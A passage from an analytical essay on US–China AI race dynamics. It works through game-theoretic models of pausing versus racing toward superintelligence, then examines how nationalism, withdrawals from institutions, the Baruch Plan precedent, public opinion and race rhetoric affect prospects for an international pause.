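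Distrust can produce a race even when neither state wants to get ahead. Suppose both have the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, and A knows that B prefers a joint pause. A also thinks there is a 40% chance that B doubts A's intentions and will race to protect itself. That leaves a 60% chance that B will pause, which is below the 2/3 threshold, so A races. If B reasons in the same way, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each may then take the other's racing as proof that its own suspicions were correct.

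Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could escape the trap by committing to pause if its rival does. Even a public promise helps a little, since breaking it would damage the state's credibility. Verification could provide much more confidence.

### Four outcomes in one model

In these games, the payoffs are chosen to illustrate a point. Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not yet undergone peer review, derive theirs from four quantities:

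- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when a safe victory by the rival is as good as one's own, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm that a catastrophe does to each state, measured against a safe victory worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or extra speed affects who wins.

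Each state chooses once between pausing and racing. If the winner paused, its AI is safe, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. A state gets a payoff of 1 for a safe victory, 1 − W for a safe defeat and −C for a catastrophe.

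If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the states are otherwise evenly matched, the one that races alone wins 82% of the time.

Applying the formulas to evenly matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, gives each state these expected payoffs:

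| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Races alone | Both race | Pauses alone | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | None |

The same contest is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a trust game when C is 2 or 5. When C is 10, each state prefers to pause even if its rival races. The worse a catastrophe would be, the less confidence a state needs in its rival for a pause to be worthwhile.

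The appendix gives exact thresholds. Let q be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let s = 0.85 be the safety level of a state that races. The state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × (1 − q) − 1

It pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × (1 − q) − 1

For evenly matched states (q = 0.5), both race if C is below 1.59 and both pause if C is above 8.86. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on trust.

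The fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses, requires a capability gap. With Δ = 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. The leader will pause at any value of C if the laggard pauses, and when C is above 1.35 if the laggard races. The laggard will pause when C is above 3.56 if the leader pauses, and when C is above 16.4 if the leader races. Both therefore race when C is below 1.35, only the leader pauses when C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause when C is above 3.56.

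In the middle range, the leader is likely to win without taking risks, whereas the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and about 6% if only the leader pauses, but pausing makes the leader much more likely to lose. In this example, a large gap removes the problem of trust but not the problem that the laggard has little to lose.

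A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a joint pause easier. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the point at which evenly matched states are no longer certain to race drops from 1.59 to 0.81. With a gap of 0.2, the point at which the laggard joins a pause drops from 3.56 to 2.19. W includes hostility between the states, so it acts much like enmity in the earlier race models, and nationalism could raise it in the same way.

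Greater technological uncertainty also favors a pause. When the states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, trust begins to matter at C = 0.76, and both states pause once C exceeds 2.16. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, one state always builds superintelligence and σ affects only which one, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a higher σ favors a pause by making extra speed less likely to settle the race.

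The model may make a pause look too attractive by assuming that it removes all risk. But a pause in the model still ends with one state building superintelligence safely and, if W is 1, taking everything. This makes it less attractive to a laggard, which would be accepting a probable defeat by joining. A lasting ban under which nobody won might appeal much more to the laggard and much less to the leader.

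Two other works from RAND, a US research organisation, also find that the danger can make cooperation possible. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that mutual restraint can become stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that adding existential risks to its model could create the conditions for cooperation.

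### Racing at an expected loss

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the state that deploys advanced AI first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI has a value V and costs I to deploy. It works as intended with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The follower receives a share S of the value if the AI works. The payoffs are:

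Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, this cost cancels out, and if S is below 1/2 the state prefers to lead whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Leading has a positive expected payoff only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. For example, if π = 0.85, I = 0.1, D = 10 and S = 0, the region runs from V = 0.12 to V = 1.88. If V is 1, the leader expects −0.75 and the follower −1.5, so each state tries to lead. Doubling D to 20 raises the upper limit to 3.65 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either state.

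Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back. In his model, a state that doesn't deploy AI has no such protection, because its rival deploys anyway.

That assumption largely explains why Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues. He models a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. He compares leading with following, but not with an outcome in which neither state deploys. If mutual restraint were possible and gave each state 0, the example with V = 1 would be a trust game. A state would prefer 0 to −0.75 if its rival held back, but would still prefer to lead if its rival was about to deploy.

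Suppose each state has an equal chance of being first if both try to deploy. Each then expects a payoff of −1.125, compared with −1.5 from holding back alone, so h is 0.375. With D = 10, k is 0.75, and by the confidence formula a state needs more than 1/3 confidence in its rival's restraint. With D = 20, h stays the same but k rises to 2.25, and the required confidence falls to 1/7. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier for states that still consider mutual restraint possible, but it doesn't deter states that have given up on it.

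Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to share the prize. But if mutual restraint were possible, a disaster could help even without changing the payoffs, provided that each government believed the other had also become more afraid.

His model does include a danger that greater fear can make worse. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to work than its rival's, it will also think that leading makes the world safer. Suppose it puts these chances at 85% and 75%. With D = 10, leading then seems to prevent an expected loss of 1, which is more than the 0.75 it would otherwise gain by leading instead of following. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to deploy first. Two nationalist governments could each believe that their own engineers' AI is more likely to work, and at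 least one would be wrong.

Sharing the prize works better than fear in this model. If the follower were sure of receiving half the value, neither state would gain by leading. Tan also proposes making developers post a large deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. A government could impose this requirement on companies, but no authority could easily impose it on the United States or China.

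### Rivals that can respond to each other

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states choose once, and in Tan's model the game ends when one state deploys. A state that slows down in either model cannot wait to see whether its rival does the same. The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can wait, because they can change speed at any time. These companies maximise profits, so the results apply to governments only by analogy.

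A firm's profits grow as its own technology advances and shrink as its rival's does. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, which risks disaster because their technology gets ahead of safety research, or slow down to keep pace with that research.

If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a shared slow pace. If the risk is moderate, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck racing even though both would earn more by slowing down, as in a trust game. If the risk is high, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

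Suppose, for example, that each firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. Racing raises a firm's own profits by 6.7% a year and lowers its rival's by 3.3%. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the annual risk of disaster doesn't depend on how far the firms are ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then put the lower cutoff at an annual risk of about 1.7% and the upper cutoff at about 3.3%.

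Whether tied firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety research they start. If they are slightly ahead, they both pause until it catches up. If they are far ahead, they race, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and would not remove the danger from the systems they already have. In the same example, tied firms will wait up to about 3.7 years for safety research to catch up if the annual risk is 3%, and up to about 5.6 years if it is 4%. If the same logic applies to states, a pause that both sides would accept now might no longer suit either of them if they delay and AI moves further ahead of safety research.

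Two firms can sustain a shared slow pace if each threatens to race when the other speeds up, but the threat works only if each notices the other speeding up in time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a related race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. In their model, when monitoring is at or below a certain threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain.

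The threat also depends on the race having no end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind goes on earning profits and can try to catch up. A state might expect no later chance to respond if its rival built superintelligence first and gained a decisive advantage. The closer that moment seemed, the more the state's position would resemble the one Tan describes. States could therefore find it easier to restrain each other when superintelligence is still far off than when it is close.

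The firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to care about that harm. But it may fear conquest, which the model doesn't include, and no higher authority can order it to slow down.

### What leaders believe about the danger

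In all these models, states act on what they believe, and leaders may be badly wrong about the risk. In the example from Roussel and colleagues with evenly matched states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the state that races alone wins 82% of the time. If ρ is the chance that its AI then causes a catastrophe, it prefers a joint pause only if

ρ(1 + C) > 0.39

When ρ is 15%, C must be at least 1.59. A government that thinks the same gain in speed carries a risk of only 1% will want to race alone unless C is at least 38. Two governments that agree on how bad a loss of control would be could therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they estimate the risk differently.

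A single optimistic government can cause a race. Suppose that two evenly matched states accept the 15% figure, but one sets C at 1 and the other at 5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would join a pause, but it prefers racing to pausing alone, so it races too. It would pause alone only if it set C above 8.86. Roussel and colleagues treat C as a single known quantity and leave such differences in belief to future work.

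They do argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat. A government can easily sign a declaration and still conclude that the danger is a reason to build the technology first.

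How bad leaders think defeat would be may matter even more than how they estimate the risk. When W is 1, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, so a state that rates the two as equally bad has a C of 0. If C is 0, σ is 0.1 and the risk is 15%, the laggard prefers to race at every capability gap, so a joint pause is never stable.

Katzke and Futerman recognise this problem and give an example. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will develop it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, which is far above the 1 in 9 that Katzke and Futerman's other payoffs require.

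The result can change if the United States considers defeat less bad than extinction. Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and let d be the harm of defeat as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If the United States holds back and there is a 20% chance that China goes ahead, the expected harm is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9d), compared with 0.1 if the United States goes ahead. Holding back is therefore the better choice if U.S. leaders consider defeat less than 4/9 as bad as extinction.

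The physicist Arthur Compton took that view during the Second World War. When he discussed the danger that worried Teller, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The scholar Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, points out that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state. That gives leaders a reason to fear extinction as much as defeat. In the models, however, when defeat looks likely, a pause serves a state's interest only if its leaders fear extinction considerably more than defeat. A government that puts the nation first may find that ranking harder to accept than one that also cares about people elsewhere.

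Leaders' interests may also differ from those of the state they govern. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States faces a presidential election every four years, which can favour short-term choices that harm the country later. A pause could make a government look weak well before the next election, while the catastrophe the pause was meant to prevent might be a decade away.

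## How nationalist governments treat international commitments

A leader who agrees to an AI pause may lose votes at the next election, and nationalism could increase that loss. Nationalism could also obstruct an agreement in three other ways. Nationalist leaders may care more about staying ahead of a rival than about what both countries would gain. They may leave international institutions or stop funding them. They may also let contacts between experts and diplomats lapse, leaving fewer people able to negotiate a deal. Most of the evidence on these four effects comes from outside AI, and it is much stronger for some than for others.

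### Voters and concessions

Americans disapprove more of presidents who make concessions to a rival, according to an experiment that Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran in spring 2017. They told a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional president in 2027 who faced tense relations with China over the Arctic. Some respondents read that he was a hawk, who favours confrontation, and others that he was a dove, who favours compromise. Half read that he had removed troops and cancelled military exercises, and half that he had kept the existing policy. The concession raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12.

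The experiment tested how a one-sided gesture affects a leader's approval. In a joint pause, China would give something up too, which should make the policy easier to defend. But even when respondents learned that China had responded with friendship, the dove still lost some approval, and only the hawk gained any.

Foreign leaders can also make compromise politically harder. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024), a survey experiment on presidential approval, found that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader increased the approval a president could expect from war and reduced the value of compromise. Nationalist rhetoric may therefore do much of its damage through voters in the other country. A hostile speech in Beijing, for example, can make it harder for an American president to compromise, whatever his own views.

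Politicians can also win votes by attacking international institutions. In another US experiment, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a candidate can rally support by announcing a withdrawal from an international organisation. Yet a large share of respondents wanted to stay in these organisations, even imperfect ones, so a government that stays in can find support too.

### The hawk's advantage

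The 23-point gap between the hawk and the dove suggests that a hard-line government could sometimes reach an agreement more easily than a conciliatory one. Respondents were more confident that a concession served the national interest when it came from a hawk, who would not normally want to make one. They also came to see the hawk as a moderate. The usual example is Richard Nixon, whose anti-communist record protected him at home when he visited China in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) describes the earlier evidence for this advantage as mixed, but its own experiments supported it.

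Hawks could find it easier than doves to win support at home for an agreement and still deliver fewer agreements, because they seek them less often. For example, if a hawk seeks an agreement 10% of the time and wins enough support in 80% of those attempts, the hawk delivers one 8% of the time. A dove who seeks one 50% of the time and wins enough support in 40% of those attempts delivers one 20% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often hawks would choose to make peace, because it began with a president who had already chosen what to do.

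The rival's political system matters too. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less than their leaders about foreign affairs, so a hawk's word reassures them. An autocrat does not need to reassure the public in this way, and the elites who can remove him are usually well informed. A dove's greater willingness to negotiate therefore matters more in an autocracy. Goldfien tested this on two pairs of democratic hawks and autocratic doves: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat in the peace between Israel and Egypt. In both cases, the hawk wanted to deal with the dove because the dove seemed serious about cooperation.

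Two successes cannot show how often the same pairing fails. But if Goldfien is right, the best pairing for an AI agreement would be a hawkish American president and a conciliatory Chinese leader, and a shift to a harder line in Beijing would do more harm than one in Washington.

The evidence on hawks applies only partly to nationalists. A hawkish president may favour force to defend allies, while a nationalist may want to keep out of foreign quarrels. A nationalist who has promised never to sign away the country's sovereignty might also find a treaty harder to explain than a hawk who has only promised to be tough.

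### Relative gains

Nationalism could strengthen the concern with relative gains that realists see in every state, since it makes national standing a goal in itself. A small change to the trust game shows how much difference it could make. Suppose that a state values each outcome at its own payoff minus λ times its rival's payoff, where λ measures how much it minds the rival's success. With the same payoffs as before, the values become:

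- Both pause: 4 − 4λ
- Race alone: 3
- Both race: 2 − 2λ
- Pause alone: −3λ

The state should now pause only if the probability that its rival will pause, p, satisfies

p > (2 + λ)/(3 − 3λ)

The threshold is the original 67% when λ is 0, 78% when λ is 0.1 and 92% when λ is 0.2. When λ is above 0.25, the state prefers to race even if it is certain that its rival will pause, so the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts just over a quarter as much weight on holding its rival back as on its own gains would therefore refuse a pause that benefits both.

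Under this formula, if a shared disaster costs both states 10, each values the outcome at −10(1 − λ), so a state with λ = 0.5 counts the disaster as only half as bad because its rival suffers too. Few leaders would see the destruction of their own country as less bad because a rival was also destroyed. Concern about relative gains is a more plausible obstacle to limits on AI's economic and military uses than to an agreement that leaders believe will prevent extinction.

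Voters seem to compare shares as well. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, approval in certain conflicts followed a sense of fairness. A leader maximising approval would prefer an equal division of whatever was in dispute, and would run risks to avoid accepting less. Wanting an equal share is a milder demand than wanting to stay ahead, and a treaty can satisfy both sides if they agree on what counts as equal. Such agreement is difficult for an AI pause, which leaves the leader ahead and the laggard behind. American voters could object that they were giving up a lead, and Chinese officials could object that the pause kept China behind.

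### Nationalism and aggression

Nationalism could also undermine agreements less directly, by making governments more aggressive. This is hard to test, because conflict also increases nationalism. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli tried to get around this problem by studying qualification for the football World Cup. Between 1958 and 2010, many countries tried to qualify by finishing near the top of a table after a series of games, and a point or two could decide whether they succeeded. These close cases were largely decided by luck, so Bertoli could compare countries that narrowly qualified with countries that narrowly missed out, 142 in all, much as a medical trial compares patients who do and don't receive a drug.

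The countries that went to the World Cup and those that did not had similar records of aggression beforehand. Bertoli counted the militarised disputes each country then started, meaning explicit threats, displays or uses of force against another state. The countries that went started significantly more disputes (p < 0.01), and their disputes were more serious. On a scale from 1 for a threat to 20 for the start of a war, their most severe action over the next two years had a median score of 15, compared with 11 for the countries that did not go. The effect was larger in non-democracies and where football was the most popular sport. A second comparison, of 78 countries that had narrowly qualified for or missed regional championships, gave a similar result.

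The news site Inverse quotes Bertoli's estimate that going to the World Cup increases aggression by about two-fifths as much as a revolution does. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) reports that disputes between countries that had played each other at the tournament rose from 9 to 21, but that comparison rests on few events and much of the rise could be due to chance. The main result, that going to the World Cup increases aggression, is stronger. However, it concerns a burst of national feeling that subsided within about two years, and most of the disputes fell far short of war. It shows that such bursts can make a state more belligerent, but not that nationalist governments break agreements.

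Researchers also dispute whether nationalism explains the World Cup effect. Kathleen Powers, a political scientist at Dartmouth, reviewed this debate in 2021 for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. She cites surveys in which nationalists saw more foreign threats and were more likely to support military action. But in her own research, the link between nationalism and support for escalation was weaker among people who thought of their nation as a group of equals committed to fairness than among those who thought of it as a unified family. In another study she describes, watching a video of the opening ceremony of the 2008 Beijing Olympics made Chinese participants more nationalist but no more hawkish about the islands that China disputes with Japan.

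National feeling can even help cooperation. Powers reports that people from South Korea, Japan and China trusted each other more after affirming their own national identity. Norwegian governments have made peacemaking a matter of national pride, and a government could do the same with leadership on AI safety. Powers notes, however, that researchers have studied nationalism's effect on conflict much more than its effect on cooperation.

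### Why countries leave institutions

If nationalism made governments abandon their commitments, nationalist governments should leave international organisations more often than others. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. About 80% of the exits were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year, and the rate has not risen recently.

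Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between nationalism or populism and withdrawal from international organisations. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or if they were losing power and expected to have less influence later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to bargain for change. They also found that organisations with strong enforcement powers were no more likely to lose members, which counts against the idea that states leave mainly to escape outside control.

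The finding is the best general evidence against a simple link between nationalism and broken commitments, but it has two limits. First, a nationalist government might leave an organisation because nationalism has moved its preferences away from other governments'. A statistical test that compares governments with equally unusual preferences would understate nationalism's effect. Second, governments can obstruct an organisation without leaving it. The United States has delayed its payments to the United Nations and blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization, and neither counts as a withdrawal.

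States carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international institutions. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He withdrew the threat after winning lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China. Hostile rhetoric can therefore be part of bargaining within an institution. The same tactic would be riskier in an AI pause, because a rival that took the threat seriously might start racing at once.

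About half of the states that leave an international organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in 1983 and came back in 2003, then left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. Few institutions suffer lasting damage from such absences. But in a fast-moving AI race, even a five-year absence could last longer than the period in which an agreement mattered.

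Most withdrawals from international organisations do not lead to others, but the exit of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. An organisation is also more likely to collapse when founding members leave. An AI agreement would depend on the United States and China, which would probably be its founders and most powerful members. Nationalism could therefore matter little in the average withdrawal but still be decisive for an AI agreement if it led one of these two governments to leave.

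### The US withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently begun leaving international organizations on a large scale. In 2025 President Trump began its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave UNESCO again, effective 31 December 2026. In January 2026 he ordered US agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 more bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 inside it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave an openly nationalist reason. The Jerusalem Post reported him as saying that many such bodies served a "globalist project" and sought to constrain American sovereignty.

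Leaving 66 bodies is a smaller change than it appears. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these are among the 66. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. The government left bodies in which it had little influence or whose aims it disliked, such as those working on development, the environment and gender. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already been disengaging from some of these bodies.

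None of the 66 appears to focus mainly on AI, though a few deal with it. These include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet and has issued statements on AI; the United Nations University, which researches AI policy; and the board through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work. The United States cannot formally leave the university or the board, because neither has states as members.

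UNESCO is more relevant to AI because its members adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. They did so without the United States, which was outside the organisation at the time. Rivalry can lead a government to join an institution as well as to leave one. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly because it feared that China would otherwise have more say over global standards.

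The withdrawals have therefore done little direct damage to international work on AI, but their indirect effect could be larger. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that leaving an organisation harms a state's reputation as a reliable partner. In the trust game, a rival that doubts American promises has less reason to pause, even if the broken promises concerned health or climate. It is unknown how far Chinese officials reason this way, and they may give more weight to how the United States has treated arms control agreements.

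### Experts and diplomats

An agreement on AI also needs people who understand the technology and know their counterparts abroad. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the diplomats who would negotiate on AI remain largely unaware of its implications. It adds that international institutions lack the speed and technical skill to keep up, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that when the United States leaves an organisation, the organisation will lose technical knowledge as well as money and leadership.

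This route is plausible, but these descriptions of weakness do not measure how often a lack of expertise has prevented an agreement. Nationalism is also only one possible cause of that lack. Diplomats might know little about AI because it has advanced so quickly, and internationalist governments cut budgets too.

Unofficial contacts can survive when official ones break down. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* gives the example of talks on AI between John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Such talks cannot bind a government, but each side can learn from them which limits the other might accept, which can make official negotiations quicker if a government later wants them. An insular government could still cut off the talks by refusing visas or treating foreign contacts as a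 security risk.

Chatham House puts more weight on conflicting interests than on lost capacity. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees little reason to limit them by treaty. China, in this account, cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its training processes or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. Less nationalist governments in both countries would still face these problems, though they might accept inspection more readily if they trusted each other more.

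### The Baruch Plan

Cooperation on a dangerous technology can also fail when governments are enthusiastic about international institutions. The United States helped found the United Nations in 1945, and the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. That June the American representative on the commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to weapons. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

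The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied with the same steps in the opposite order. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months, with arrangements for control to follow. Each country would have had to take the first risk under the other's plan. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project under Baruch's plan while the United States still had a monopoly. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up that monopoly before it could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

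Events outside the talks made it harder to build trust. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, while Soviet scientists were already working on their own. In December, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

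American insularity does not explain this failure, because the government that made the offer was also helping to build the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Soviet insularity may have contributed, since the Soviet Union was highly secretive and wary of foreigners. But even a more open Soviet government would have had reason to fear a permanent American advantage. The case suggests that a less nationalist government in one country is not enough for an agreement, and that the order in which each side gives something up can matter as much as goodwill.

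### What the public thinks about limits on AI

Americans seem to favour restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated its poll. About 60% of Americans supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, and 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

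These figures measure support for restraint in general. A person can believe nobody should build superintelligence yet and still want the United States to build it first if China goes ahead. Mattes and Weeks's experiment gives some reason to expect this, because Americans reacted badly to a one-sided military concession to China. The 64% figure is therefore much better evidence of support for a joint pause than for an American pause while China continues.

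The totals also don't show whether nationalists are more likely than others to oppose a treaty. Researchers could test this directly by measuring how nationalist each respondent is, then asking randomly assigned groups about an American pause, a joint pause that both sides can check, or a pause that China has refused to join. If nationalists rejected only the first and third, nationalism would be an obstacle to trusting China but not to an agreement itself. If they rejected all three, better verification would do little to persuade them.

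Chinese opinion on AI seems much more optimistic than American opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People can also like AI products and still want limits on superintelligence, so the difference does not show that Chinese people would oppose a pause.

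Public opinion may constrain the American and Chinese governments differently. An American president who wanted a treaty would need Senate support and could lose voters over it. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so their decision would depend more on what they and the party elite believe about American intentions and the danger of falling behind.

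## How the belief in a race changes what states do

Chinese leaders judge American intentions partly by what Americans say about AI, and American officials and companies often say the two countries are in a race. Such a claim can be false at first and come true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

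### How a false belief can come true

Suppose American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing to build superintelligence. They drop safety rules that might slow their own companies and try to keep advanced chips out of China. Chinese leaders see a rival that says it must dominate AI and is trying to hold them back, so they spend more on AI and share less about it. American leaders then take the extra spending as proof that China was racing all along.

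That last inference is a mistake, and the trust game shows how much difference it can make. With the payoffs used earlier, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose American officials see a 60% chance that China would hold back if the United States did, and a 40% chance that it is set on racing whatever happens. They race, and so does China. China would have raced in either case, so its racing reveals nothing about its original intentions, and the estimate should stay at 60%. But officials who overlook their own influence might assume that a China willing to hold back would have raced only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, their estimate that China was willing then becomes

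(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.23

It would now be much harder to persuade these officials to stop, although they have learned nothing about what China wanted.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of being in one. Talk alone can make careful public discussion of AI harder and can start a real race. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Better information about a rival's aims might end a race that exists only in rhetoric, but once both sides are racing, each has a reason to continue even if it understands the other perfectly. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the US security think tank CNAS, also warned that the "AI arms race" narrative was creating new risks.

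Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has since gone further, arguing in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. In 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

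Parts of the self-fulfilling sequence have already happened. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how President Trump rescinded an order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later, the White House published an AI plan, "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), these controls made AI development in China more costly and uncertain, and Chinese developers adapted by building models that need less computing power and using hardware that complies with the rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's escalating response as a snowball effect.

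Race rhetoric can also weaken people in the rival country who want restraint. Samm Sacks, a US expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

So far, though, China's visible response has mainly been to reduce its dependence on American technology, which falls far short of a crash programme to build superintelligence. According to the American Enterprise Institute (2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the claims of American AI labs had not been more destabilising. He said that if he were Xi Jinping, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. One likely answer is that Chinese leaders do not believe the labs. Ó hÉigeartaigh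 and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. If disbelief is the reason, the danger could grow quickly once it fades, even if American rhetoric stays the same.

### Who spreads the belief

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, along with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The belief in a race already had support at the top of government. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials had privately aimed every move at keeping China from getting to advanced AI first.

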